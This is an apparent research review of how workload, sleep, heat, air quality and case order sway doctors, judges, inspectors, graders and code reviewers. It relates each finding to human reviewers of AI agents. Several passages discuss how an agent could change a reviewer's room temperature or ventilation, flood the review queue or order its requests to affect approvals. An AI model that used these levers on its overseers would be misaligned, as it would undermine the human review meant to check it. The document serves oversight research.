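Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues studied workload at the moment of decision in *Thinking versus Doing* (2026). They used two years of records from the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, covering 76,001 visits and 610 doctors, residents and nurse practitioners. The records gave the time of every test order and note edit to the second.

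Measuring load was the difficult part. A count of what doctors do for their patients won't serve, because load might change what they do. So the team measured it in steps:

1. Predict how much work each patient will need, using only what the hospital knows before a doctor is involved, such as the main complaint, vital signs and the triage nurse's score.
2. At each moment, list the patients for whom the doctor has done something in the past 90 minutes.
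3. Leave out the patient whose care is under study.
4. Add up the predicted work for the rest.

The number of patients accounted for 86% of the variation in this measure, and the complexity of their cases for the rest. Doctors mostly take the next patient on a shared board, so it is largely luck whether somebody with stomach pain gets a doctor with two other patients or seven. The analysis compared each doctor with the same doctor at other times and adjusted for the hour, the time since the shift began and the load earlier in the shift. This separates present load from accumulated tiredness better than most studies do.

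Handel and colleagues also start from rational inattention, but in their model doctors can learn either by thinking about the patient or by ordering tests. A heavier workload makes thinking harder but doesn't make tests harder to order, so the model predicts that busy doctors will think less and test more.

The orders fit that prediction. When load rose by one standard deviation, doctors ordered 4% more diagnostic tests at a time. They ordered at least 7% more of the 25 most common tests and about 5% fewer of the others. From the least loaded fifth of the data to the most loaded, common tests rose by almost a fifth and rarer ones fell by about a sixth. Doctors also spent 7% less time on each edit of a patient's notes. Medication orders, which require less diagnostic thought, did not change. The tests gave very slightly less information about what was wrong with the patient, by about 0.01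 bits.

A programmer reviewing an AI agent's code might respond similarly, running the standard tests but skipping the slow reading that would reveal an unusual fault.

### The 28% rise in admissions

The study's best-known finding is that doctors were 28% more likely to admit a patient to hospital when their load was in the highest tenth of the data than when it was in the lowest tenth. The average admission rate was 24%, so this is a difference of nearly 7 percentage points.

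Handel and colleagues attribute the extra admissions under heavy workloads to caution, because a doctor who knows less about a patient is less willing to send that patient home. In support, they estimate that the extra patients were healthier than those usually admitted, with about half the rate of abnormal vital signs. Crowding seems an unlikely cause, because the department was about as full when doctors had heavy workloads as when they did not.

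However, the team measured load differently for tests and admissions. For tests, it used the doctor's load at the moment of the order. For admissions, it used the highest load at any point during the patient's stay, and a longer stay gives more chances for a high peak. If admitted patients also tend to spend longer in the emergency department, peak load and admissions will rise together even if load doesn't influence the decision.

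In the paper's appendix, the team replaced peak load with average load over the stay, and the effect on admissions disappeared. In comparisons of the same doctor at different times, a rise of one standard deviation in average load went with an admission rate 1 percentage point lower. Medication orders had not responded to load at the moment of ordering, but they rose by 14% with each standard deviation of peak load, as they would if peak load partly measured length of stay. Average load is also flawed, because hours of quiet waiting can dilute the few busy minutes when the doctor decided. Still, a result that changes sign under another defensible measure is weak support for a 7-point effect. The effects on tests are smaller but better supported.

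The same caution applies to a simulation in which Handel and colleagues sent each new patient to the least loaded doctor on duty. The admission rate fell from 23.8% to 22.2%, and average diagnostic tests per patient fell from 4.6 to 3.8. The estimates behind these figures also use peak load. The simulation is interesting mainly because a scheduler controls load without adding staff or changing how many patients each doctor sees.

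### Sleep loss and the duty-hours trials

Sleep loss is the only one of these strains that researchers have studied in large randomised trials of working doctors. There is strong evidence that it impairs basic skills. *The Impact of Surgical Scheduling on Outcomes in Lumbar Laminectomy* cites simulations in which surgical residents (doctors in specialist training) worked more slowly and made more errors after a night on call. The start time of a real operation does not reliably predict its outcome. *Whether the start time of elective lung surgery impacts perioperative outcomes* lists several studies that linked late starts to worse results and several that found no link.

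*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports an early trial that randomly assigned first-year doctors at a Boston hospital to a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, or to one without such shifts. Serious errors were 36% more common on the traditional schedule. In a companion study, doctors on the shorter schedule slept nearly six hours more per week and had less than half as many lapses of attention at night.

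Two much larger trials then compared rules on trainee doctors' working hours. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training*, assigned 117 American surgical programmes either to the standard limits or to flexible ones that allowed longer shifts and less time off between them. Death or serious complications followed 9.1% of operations under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones. The iCOMPARE trial, in 63 internal-medicine programmes, also found that flexible rules did not lead to meaningfully more deaths.

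These results don't show that sleep loss is harmless. In iCOMPARE, doctors slept an average of 6.85 hours a day under flexible rules and 7.03 under standard rules, and this difference of about eleven minutes is too small to reveal much about the effects of sleep loss. Deaths are also an insensitive measure of a junior doctor's judgement, because nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many mistakes before they harm patients.

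The most informative trial for comparing sleep with workload is Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues' *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), which tested whether the Boston finding held in six children's intensive-care units. This time doctors made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days against 79.0 on the longer ones. But the units had fewer doctors on duty at any one time under the shorter schedule, so each looked after 8.8 patients on average, compared with 6.7 under the longer one. After the team adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors.

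That adjustment came after the fact, and the trial didn't assign workload at random. Results also varied across the six units, with errors rising in three, staying about the same in two and falling in one. Even so, the trial suggests that extra patients can cancel the benefit of extra rest.

### Which strain has the best support

The evidence on lapses and mistakes is strongest for sleep loss. The Boston trial randomised the schedules, and the companion study found that sleep and attention changed along with errors. But an overseer's errors matter to an AI agent only if they favour the agent. A sleepy doctor who misreads a dose does not favour any particular answer, and none of these trials measured whether tired doctors say yes more often.

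Cognitive load has the strongest evidence for consistently changing what professionals choose. That evidence comes from test orders rather than admissions, and mainly from one hospital, so it needs to be replicated elsewhere. The evidence is weakest for tiredness built up over an ordinary shift, though this has attracted the most attention. Its largest effects come from studies in which the cases may also have changed with the time of day, and the best-designed study is compatible with an effect of only a few percentage points.

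It is much less clear whether a heavy workload would lead someone overseeing AI to approve more requests or fewer. The busy emergency doctors ordered the usual tests and, if the admissions result holds, also chose the safer option. Those tendencies are compatible in a hospital, but they may conflict for a reviewer with nine open requests from a coding agent, because the usual answer is to approve and the safe one is to refuse or ask for more time. Rational inattention predicts more approvals when most requests are good and mistakes in either direction are about equally harmful. If the reviewer expects a wrong approval to do far more harm than a wrong refusal, the same theory can predict more refusals, in which case an agent that flooded the queue would make approval less likely.

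## Temperature and air

Software already runs the heating, cooling and ventilation in many large offices, so an AI system with access to a building's controls could make a reviewer's room warmer or stuffier without changing the work under review. Researchers know little about how this would affect the reviewer's decisions. Most of the evidence on heat and professional judgement concerns the weather outside courthouses, and the best-known finding did not hold up when the data were re-analysed.

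### Hot days in immigration court

Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, matched about 207,000 American asylum cases from 2000 to 2004 with the weather in each judge's city. After adjusting for the judge, the applicant's nationality, the season, air pollution and other weather conditions, they estimated that a 10°F (5.6°C) rise in outdoor temperature lowered the share of successful applications by 1.075 percentage points.

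The paper's abstract gives the effect as 6.55%, which is the same 1.075-point fall expressed relative to the average grant rate. The two figures imply that judges granted about 16.4% of applications, and that the rate would be about 15.3% on a day 10°F warmer. That is about one fewer grant per hundred applications, though a reader who sees only the relative figure could easily think it was six or seven. The relative figure is large mainly because grants were rare. If judges had approved 80% of applications, the same fall of 1.075 points would have been a relative fall of 1.3%.

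An effect on even one applicant in a hundred would be troubling, particularly as the judges worked in air-conditioned buildings. The result also seemed solid, because the association almost vanished when Heyes and Saberian replaced the temperature on the day of the case with the temperature a day earlier, a day later or 100 days away.

Spamann (2022), in *Comment on “Temperature and Decisions”*, went through the study's data and code and found a series of mistakes. One was that the study counted applications as denials when applicants had withdrawn them (20% of the total) or abandoned them (another 7%). This should have hidden an effect of heat, because a judge's mood can't change a case that the applicant has dropped, but the estimate shrank by about a fifth when Spamann kept only the cases that judges had granted or denied.

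Heyes and Saberian meant to average the temperature from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m., but they did not convert the weather records from Greenwich time, so the winter average for Los Angeles ran from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. They also used readings from the wrong city for seven courts. For the court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, they used the weather in Arlington, Texas.

A subtler problem is that Heyes and Saberian took the date in their records for the day of the hearing, when it was the day the judge completed the case. In 40% of the cases that judges decided, completion came after the last hearing, and a judge who rules in writing can choose when to do it. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, relays an example from Spamann. Some judges may hate refusing people to their face, so they put off the refusals and write them up on days when it is too hot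 to go out. Refusals would then cluster on hot days even though heat had changed no decision, much as Glöckner's clock-watching judge produces a decline without ruling differently. Roodman doubts that this happens often, but finds it no less likely than outdoor heat swaying a judge in a cooled courtroom.

The table shows the estimate after each of Spamann's corrections. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error is compatible with no effect.

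| Version of the analysis | Change in grants per 10°F (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| As published, 2000–2004 | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Right cities and local time | −0.67 | 0.27 |
| Better handling of distant or missing pollution readings | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Fresh data, and only cases that a judge granted or denied | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| The same for 1990–2019 | +0.27 | 0.14 |
| 1990–2019, with hearing dates and fiscal years | +0.30 | 0.13 |

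Correcting the study using only the years it covered removed almost two-thirds of the effect. Using the longer run of records, with more than 600,000 usable decisions, reversed the sign. Spamann does not conclude that warm weather makes judges generous, because the most cautious 95% confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.82 points, just includes zero. But that interval excludes a fall anywhere near as large as the original one.

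### The reply, and an outside opinion

In *Correction to “Temperature and Decisions”*, Heyes and Saberian (2022) fixed several of the errors and acknowledged Spamann's finding for other years, but described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". Their new estimate for 2000 to 2004 was a fall of 0.97 points per 10°F, with a standard error of 0.48.

Unlike the original study, this estimate depends on leaving out Chinese applicants, who made up about a quarter of the cases. When Spamann put them back into the corrected data, the fall was 0.37 points with a standard error of 0.38, almost the same as his own figure.

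Heyes and Saberian justified the exclusion by pointing to a rule that, from 1996, let people seek asylum from coercive population control. Most of these applicants were affected by China's one-child policy, and Congress capped such grants at 1,000 a year. Heyes and Saberian argued that these cases followed different criteria and rested on facts that were easier to prove. Roodman takes this to mean that judges had less discretion, which would leave less room for heat to affect their decisions.

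Roodman, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the dispute in the form of a judge's opinion and found this argument weak. Judges disagreed about Chinese applicants as much as about anyone else. In roughly the same years, one judge never granted them asylum and another did so 90% of the time. If these cases had left judges little choice, the estimated effect of heat on them should have been close to zero. Instead, Heyes and Saberian's method gives a strongly positive effect, as though heat made judges kinder to Chinese applicants and harsher to everyone else. The cap is no better a reason, because a judge who grants asylum has made a decision even if the applicant then waits a year for it to take effect.

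Roodman concludes that the only workable explanation for all the results is "filtration", which covers both publication bias and analytic flexibility. Neither need involve dishonesty or even awareness. Heyes and Saberian had nine weather and pollution variables to choose from, and in related papers they had treated pollution as the cause and temperature as a control. They had published no plan committing them to temperature in advance. They could also have used a larger set of asylum records, which a paper they cite had already used to study whether one asylum decision influences the next.

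The best evidence on the other side is that the revised result passes most of the original paper's robustness checks. But the original result also passed them, and corrections later removed most of it. The tests that substitute another day's weather are less reassuring than they look, because a chance association with the original day's temperature would also disappear.

Heyes and Saberian reported that heat lowered parole grants in California from 2012 to 2015, by 1.56 points per 10°F in the original paper and 3.57 after corrections. Roodman applied the corrected method to the next four years and found a fall of 0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.78. He points out that he chose this test himself and did not register it in advance, but it was simple and left him few choices. Given all this evidence, there is no good reason to expect outdoor temperature to change asylum decisions noticeably.

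### Heat in other courts

Spamann also analyzed nearly 472,000 sentencing decisions by American federal judges. A 10°F rise changed the chance of a prison sentence by 0.12 percentage points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.35. Heyes and Saberian replied that immigration judges have unusually wide discretion. They may, but federal judges also have plenty of discretion, and the larger sentencing sample makes smaller effects easier to detect.

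The most precise null result comes from *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions* (Evans and Siminski, 2021, *Series of Unsurprising Results in Economics*), which analysed 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales, Australia. A 10°F rise was associated with a 0.04-point increase in the chance of a guilty outcome, and the 95% interval excludes an increase of more than about 0.15 points. Evans and Siminski also found no effect on the severity of punishments.

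Because 89% of these cases ended in a guilty outcome, an average over all of them could hide an effect on close cases. For drink-driving, the most common offence, the figure was 99%, so there were almost no outcomes for heat to change. Assault is a better test, since between a fifth and just over a quarter of defendants did not receive a guilty outcome. Evans and Siminski found no significant effect for assault, and their standard errors are consistent with a shift of at most about 0.6 points per 10°F.

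Two studies of hotter places do report effects. *Heat and law enforcement* (Behrer and Bolotnyy, 2024) used records of more than 10 million arrests in Texas and the court cases that followed. On days with an average temperature above 90°F (32°C), judges dismissed just under 5% fewer cases (all percentages here are relative changes), prison terms were about 6.5% longer and fines were about 4% higher. Convictions rose by about 1%, which was not statistically significant, and prosecutors' decisions did not change.

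Behrer and Bolotnyy suggest that prosecutors are less exposed because they work in teams over several days, whereas judges often decide alone and in a hurry. That is plausible, but they don't test it with their data. They also note that some dismissals happen because witnesses fail to appear, which the judge can't control.

The other positive result comes from work in India, which Roodman cites, as do Behrer and Bolotnyy. Among about 910,000 criminal verdicts from 2010 to 2018, convictions were 1.1 percentage points more common on days when the temperature passed 37.7°C (100°F), compared with a usual rate of 18%. Above 39°C, convictions rose by about 8% in relative terms across all courts and 13% in the half with worse facilities. Heat may also have affected witnesses and lawyers, so the judges may not account for all of the increase.

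Nobody has checked the Texan and Indian data as Spamann checked the asylum records, and the history of that dispute is a reason to wait for such a check before relying on the results. If the results hold up, they suggest that extreme heat makes courts somewhat harsher where cooling is poor, while ordinary warm days have little effect on judges in well-cooled buildings.

### From the weather to the room

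None of these court studies measured the temperature in the courtroom. Behrer and Bolotnyy list several ways outdoor heat could affect a judge, including a hot commute, a bad night's sleep and an air conditioner that can't cool the room enough. They found that courthouses in Texas still lacked full air conditioning in 2021. A building's control system could reproduce only the last of these effects, by letting the room get hot. But a judge in a cooled room feels only a fraction of the heat outside, so the null results from Australia and the asylum courts are weak evidence about what would happen if somebody turned the cooling off.

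Experiments on indoor temperature come closer to that question. Evans and Siminski review several. In one, researchers varied the temperature of a room while holding humidity constant, and students learned and remembered best at 72°F (22°C). A later meta-analysis of 24 similar studies found much the same. However, remembering pairs of words is very different from approving or refusing a request.

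Two other sets of experiments in the review bear more directly on approval. In one, warmth made people rely more on mental shortcuts. In the other, it made consumers more inclined to go along with other people's choices, though this depended on how well they knew those people. A reviewer whose shortcut is to approve, or who tends to agree with whoever is asking, might approve more often in a warm room. The support for this is thin, because the participants were making consumer choices and the researchers explained the first set of results by the depletion of mental resources, the theory that later did badly in large replications.

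### Carbon dioxide

People breathe out carbon dioxide, so it builds up in a crowded room with little fresh air. In 2012, researchers in Berkeley reported that people did up to 50% worse on parts of a decision-making test in conditions typical of poor ventilation. AIN's *Study* (2018), an aviation-news article, describes a flight-simulator experiment by Harvard's school of public health in which pilots performed manoeuvres less well at high concentrations of the gas. The team concluded that the gas was responsible, independently of ventilation.

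Rodeheffer, Chabal and colleagues, in *Acute Exposure to Low-to-Moderate Carbon Dioxide Levels and Submariner Decision Making*, could not reproduce the effect on decision-making. Submariners spent 45 minutes getting used to the air, then took an 80-minute computer test of the same kind used in the earlier studies. Their scores did not differ significantly between carbon dioxide levels on any of the nine measures of decision-making, even at 15,000 parts per million, more than ten times the concentrations that had seemed to harm students and office workers.

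Submariners may be used to bad air, and a null result in an unusual group doesn't rule out a small effect in an office. But it does make the largest claims hard to believe. If a stuffy meeting room halved people's scores, a far higher concentration should have lowered the submariners' scores at least a little.

### Fine particles at the chessboard

The most detailed evidence on indoor air in skilled work comes from chess. In *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, Künn, Palacios and Pestel (2023) used sensors to measure fine particles (PM2.5) in a hall in Germany during three amateur tournaments. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come mainly from sources such as traffic and industry. Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, evaluated about 30,000 moves by 121 players. It flagged a move as a meaningful error if the player, given their strength,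 should have known to avoid it.

Players made such errors on 8% of their moves. When the concentration of particles was 10 micrograms per cubic metre higher, the error rate rose by 2.1 percentage points, or 26.3% in relative terms. The study compared the same players in the same hall, at the same hour on the same day of the week, and adjusted for temperature, humidity and noise. The effect was greatest just before move 40, which players had to complete before their main allowance of time ran out.

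The effective sample is smaller than the number of moves because everyone in the hall breathed the same air during each of the 21 rounds. The result therefore rests on 21 evenings. One of them could have influenced it a lot, since particle levels reached about 70 micrograms that evening, more than three standard deviations above the average of 27.

Künn and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with games from Germany's top league between 2003 and 2019. They again found more errors on polluted days, particularly shortly before the time limit. The pattern was similar when they used only changes in pollution caused by shifts in the wind, which are unlikely to reflect traffic jams or anything else in the players' day. The league analysis relied on outdoor readings and came from the same researchers, but it makes a fluke in one hall a much less likely explanation.

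Carbon dioxide in the chess hall averaged about 1,500 parts per million and reached 2,400. *Indoor Air Quality and Cognitive Performance* (Künn, Palacios and Pestel, 2019) reports a smaller effect for it than for particles. The temperature ranged from about 22°C to 29°C. An early draft, *The Impact of Indoor Climate on Human Cognition* (Künn, Palacios and Pestel, 2019), also examined thermal conditions and singled out particles as the harmful factor. But a modest effect of heat could easily have gone undetected over so few evenings.

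### What a change in the building would do to approvals

Suppose a control system let an office warm from 22°C to 26°C, a rise of about 7°F. If each degree indoors had the same effect as a degree outdoors in the original asylum study, approvals would fall by about 0.8 percentage points. Spamann's estimate for 1990 to 2019 implies a rise of 0.2 points instead. The conversion is crude, because the judges felt only part of the outdoor change and a degree indoors might have a larger effect. No experiment has measured the effect in a reviewer's office.

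The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In Texas and India, court decisions were less favorable to defendants in the heat. If reviewers of AI agents reacted in the same way, an agent would get fewer approvals in a hot room and would do better to keep the room comfortable. The experiments on shortcuts and conformity suggest that heat would increase approvals, but they are weaker evidence about professional decisions than the court records.

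Ventilation changes several things at once, so its effects are harder to predict. Fine particles come mostly from outdoors and carbon dioxide from the people in the room, so cutting the supply of fresh air would raise the carbon dioxide but might keep some particles out. Filtering the incoming air avoids that trade-off. If the chess result also held for review work, removing 10 micrograms of particles from a room like the tournament hall would prevent about a quarter of the errors.

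More errors would not necessarily mean more approvals. A reviewer who faces 950 good requests and 50 bad ones, and misjudges 8% of each, approves 874 good requests and 4 bad ones. If worse air raises the error rate to 10.1%, as in the chess hall, the reviewer approves about 854 good requests and 5 bad ones, 19 fewer in total. This would hurt an agent submitting good work and do very little for one submitting bad work.

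The example assumes that poor air makes both kinds of mistake more common by the same amount. If poor air instead made reviewers fall back on their usual answer, and that answer was yes, they would approve more of both the good and the bad requests. Evidence from chess can't show which is more likely, because a player has no equivalent of approving by default.

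## The order in which cases are seen

An AI agent that can't control the thermostat may still control the order in which a reviewer reads its requests. Suppose a reviewer has ten requests to judge and the seventh is a close case. Its place in the queue could affect the verdict in at least three ways.

A position effect depends on where a request falls in the sequence. The reviewer might read the seventh request less carefully than the first, regardless of what the earlier ones contained. A contrast effect depends on the quality of the previous request, because mediocre work looks better after dreadful work. A compensation effect depends on the reviewer's recent decisions. Someone who has approved six requests in a row may feel that a refusal is due and become more likely to refuse the seventh.

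Researchers can rarely separate these effects using ordinary records. Reviewers usually approve good requests, so if they are harsher after a good one, the cause could be either contrast or compensation. To tell all three effects apart, researchers need cases in random order, an independent measure of each case's quality and the full sequence of decisions.

| Effect | What differs | What stays the same |
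|---|---|---|
| Position | The case's place in the queue | The case itself |
| Contrast | The quality of the previous case | The decision on the previous case |
| Compensation | The decision on the previous case | The quality of the previous case |

Compensation is the hardest to test, because a researcher can shuffle the cases but can't control how the reviewer decides them. A reviewer in a generous mood is likely to approve two requests in a row, which makes neighbouring decisions look alike and can hide compensation. Something like this may have happened on the Israeli parole boards, where Daljord and colleagues found that a grant was more likely after earlier grants.

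### Judges, loan officers and umpires

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) reports the best-known evidence for compensation, from three professions. Its basic measure is a person's approval rate after an approval minus their rate after a refusal, adjusted for the case and the person's usual leniency. The difference should be zero if the order is random and only merit counts, but it was negative in all three groups, meaning that people were less likely to approve a case after an approval than after a refusal.

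The asylum records covered 150,357 decisions by 357 American immigration judges between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges take them in the order they arrive. Overall, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. But some judges grant or refuse almost every application from a given country, so the order of cases can have little effect on their decisions. Among judges who granted between 20% and 80% of similar applications, the effect was 1.1 percentage points.

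The effect reached 3.3 points when the two cases also fell on the same day and both applicants had come to court in the same way, either by applying on their own initiative or after being caught by the authorities. Among these cases, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two refusals. The effect was about three times as large when consecutive applicants had the same nationality, and it was stronger among judges with less than eight years' experience.

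A 3.3-point effect changes fewer than 3.3% of decisions. Suppose a judge grants half of all such applications. The judge would grant about 48.3% of those that follow a grant and 51.7% of those that follow a refusal, so order would change the outcome of about 1.7% of cases. The total number of grants would stay the same. Chen and colleagues estimate that order changed 1.6% of the real judges' decisions.

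Nobody knows which of these applicants deserved asylum, so the result depends on assuming that strong and weak cases did not happen to alternate. This assumption seems safe, since a surge of refugees from one war would make consecutive cases more alike, which would hide any tendency of judges to compensate for their previous decisions.

The loan data came from an experiment that other economists had run in India. Working loan officers with an average of ten years' experience judged real applications that banks had already processed, six per session. The experimenters randomised the order and knew which loans had gone bad. They assigned each session to one of three pay schemes. Under the flat scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for every approval, good or bad, and nothing for a refusal. A stronger scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for any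 refusal. The strongest paid 50 rupees for approving a good loan and deducted 100 for approving a bad one.

Loan officers paid a flat rate were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. Among moderate officers, who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, the effect was 23 points, enough to reverse about 9% of decisions. When pay depended on accuracy, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, though moderate officers still showed an effect of about 5 points. The effect was also smaller among officers who had graduate degrees, had more experience or spent longer on the file.

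Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan made the next one slightly more likely to be bad. This pattern could have produced a false result, but the officers were poor at telling good loans from bad, approving 78% of the good ones and 62% of the bad. At those rates, the pattern would create a difference of only about half a percentage point. The effect was also weakest under the schemes that gave officers the most reason to exploit the pattern, if they had noticed it.

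The 23-point figure is harder to interpret. Under flat pay, every refusal meant giving up 20 rupees, and the officers knew that their employers might see their overall accuracy. Some may have scattered a few refusals among their approvals to look conscientious, which would produce alternation without any mistaken belief about the loans. They would still be compensating for earlier approvals, which is worrying for oversight because a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on accuracy might do the same.

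Baseball provides the largest sample. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must decide whether the ball passed through a defined zone (a "strike") or missed it (a "ball"). Cameras recorded the true location of about 1.5 million such pitches from 2008 to 2012. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike. After calling two strikes with no swing in between, they were 2.1 points less likely to call another than after calling two balls. They usually called strikes about 30% of the time.

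The effect was ten to fifteen times as large for pitches near the edge of the zone as for obvious ones. Umpires called the pitches near the edge correctly only 60% of the time. The reversals were stronger after correct calls than after mistakes, which suggests that umpires were not trying to make up for an earlier bad call against a team.

### Why a streak might feel wrong

Chen and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random sequence corrects itself in the short run. In their model, a reviewer treats cases like balls drawn from a small urn and not put back. If the urn holds five good cases and five bad ones, the chance of drawing a good one starts at 50%, then falls to 44% (four in nine) after one good case and 38% (three in eight) after two. Real cases come from a supply so large that the chance barely changes. The reviewer combines this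 mistaken expectation with the evidence in the file, so the expectation has the most influence when the evidence is unclear. This would explain why ambiguous pitches showed the largest effect.

Contrast could produce much of the same pattern, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the quality of the previous case made a difference once they had accounted for the decision on it. It made no reliable difference for judges or loan officers, which favours compensation. However, their quality scores were imperfect, and a judge's decision may show better than the score how strong the case had seemed. Umpires were slightly more likely to call the next pitch a ball after an obvious strike than after a doubtful one, as contrast would predict. Chen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule contrast out.

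A private quota is a less likely explanation. Someone aiming to approve three cases in ten should care how many of the last five they approved, not which ones. But judges and umpires reacted most to the latest decision, even when the recent total was the same. The loan sessions were too short to show this.

Chen and colleagues discuss a similar pattern that Simonsohn and Gino found in business-school interviews. Interviewers gave later applicants lower scores when the scores they had already given that day were high. Chen and colleagues also cite a speed-dating experiment in which people more often rejected a candidate who came after a very attractive one. That looks more like contrast, since the previous person's attractiveness mattered.

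### Food inspectors get stricter after a bad kitchen

Food-safety inspectors are perhaps the closest parallel to people who oversee AI systems. They have to look for faults that nobody will point out, and a fault they miss usually leaves no record. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Inspections lasted about an hour, and inspectors cited an average of 2.42 violations per inspection.

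*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), an earlier draft, gives the clearest percentages. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when an inspection might run past the time they usually finished work. At the average rate, that is about one fewer citation in every 13 inspections for each additional inspection already done that day, and one fewer in every eight when the inspection might make the inspector late. So the time of day mattered because of the work already done and the prospect of going home, rather than the hour itself. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors were saving the cleaner places for later and concluded that they were not. The study of Swedish nurses could not rule out effects this small.

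The previous establishment also affected how many violations inspectors cited, but in the opposite direction from Chen and colleagues' results. For each extra violation an inspector had found there, they cited 1.51% more at the next place, so an inspector arriving from a kitchen with ten violations would cite about 15% more than one arriving from a kitchen with none. Inspectors also cited more when the previous place had got worse since its last inspection, but they didn't cite fewer when it had improved.

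Inspectors' strictness carried over from one kitchen to the next. Contrast would instead make an average kitchen look clean after a filthy one, and compensation would make an inspector ease off after being harsh. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad kitchen changes inspectors' mood and leads them to expect more trouble at the next. The task may also explain why inspectors differ from umpires. An umpire sees every pitch and only has to classify it, whereas an inspector decides how hard to look, and one who has just found mouse droppings may check behind more fridges in the next kitchen.

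The carry-over estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* reports a correlation of 0.18 between the violations cited in one inspection and those in the inspector's previous one. The correlation is still 0.15 with each of the two inspections before that, and it should fade faster if it came mostly from the influence of the last kitchen. Much of it probably reflects strict inspectors, who cite more everywhere, or districts with dirtier kitchens. The effect of a long day also depends on adjustment, since the time already spent inspecting had almost no raw correlation with the violations cited.

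Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors could cite 11% more violations, or about 267,000 more a year if the United States inspected a million establishments annually. The calculation removes the effects of the working day and doubles the effects of the previous establishment, so the 11% isn't the share of violations that inspectors miss because of their schedules. Doubling the carry-over would make inspectors respond even more strongly to something irrelevant. Nobody independently counted the violations in these kitchens, so the data can't show how many violations inspectors missed or whether all the extra citations would have been deserved. The supplement also converts the 11% into 44% fewer hospital admissions for foodborne illness, using a result from restaurants in Los Angeles. These figures are very speculative, and Ibanez and Toffel describe them as an illustration.

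### Grading from A to Z

University marking has produced much larger datasets. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li studied coursework at a large American public university from 2014 to 2022. Teachers marked the work in Canvas, software that lists submissions by surname unless the teacher changes the setting. After excluding pass-or-fail assignments and some other records, they had a main sample of 10 million records.

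Submissions that a grader marked roughly fiftieth to sixtieth scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. Comments on later work were also more negative and less polite. The analysis adjusted for students' previous grades and background, and for the order in which they had handed in the work. The decline also appeared when graders did not mark in alphabetical order.

Pei and colleagues ordered submissions by the last time anyone changed their grades. If a student complains and the grader revises the mark, the submission moves later in the order. They report that students complained more about work marked late and treat this as a sign of worse grading, but some of that work may count as late only because the students complained.

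Surnames are a fairer test because neither the student's effort nor the grader's choice determines them. When graders followed the alphabet, students whose surnames began with A were graded eighth on average, and those with Z fortieth. Students late in the alphabet got lower marks this way than when the order was close to random. When graders worked from Z to A, students early in the alphabet were disadvantaged instead, which is the study's best evidence that order itself affects marks.

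The size of the surname effect is less clear. The paper's text gives it as about 0.15 standard deviations, but the graph of the same results has an axis that reaches only 0.02. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported a gap of 0.6 marks out of 100 between the ends of the alphabet. If marks had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, which is a guess, that gap would be 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, in line with the graph. Such a small gap also suggests that the 0.2 figure for position includes other differences between early and late submissions.

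Pei and colleagues cite two smaller studies that found no significant link between order and marks, although an effect of this size would be hard to detect in a small sample. Their paper was still under review at a journal when the University of Michigan, where they worked, publicised it.

### The last file in a code review

Code reviewers, too, usually see the changed files in alphabetical order. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analysed 219,476 proposed changes to 138 open-source projects and found that reviewers left fewer comments on files further down the list. The later files might simply have needed less comment, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

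In one experiment, 106 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed a code change spanning five short files without being told that two of the files each contained a planted defect. One defect was a condition that failed to cover a case described in the documentation. The other was a missing "break", a command that stops a program from running on into the next set of instructions. Each participant saw one defective file first and the other last, in an order chosen at random.

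| Defect | Found in first file | Found in last file |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the uncovered case were 64% lower when it came last. The detection rate fell by 25 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms. The 9-point difference for the missing "break" was not statistically significant. They suggest that the missing "break" is easier to spot as a pattern, while finding the uncovered case requires a reviewer to compare the documentation with the code.

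That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that position matters for one defect and not the other. With so few participants, chance could easily explain the gap between the 25-point and 9-point effects. The combined figures are more informative because every participant had one defect at each end. Thirty-four people found only the defect in the first file and 16 found only the one in the last. If position didn't matter, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Position therefore seems to matter in general, with a combined effect of about 17 points and a wide margin of error.

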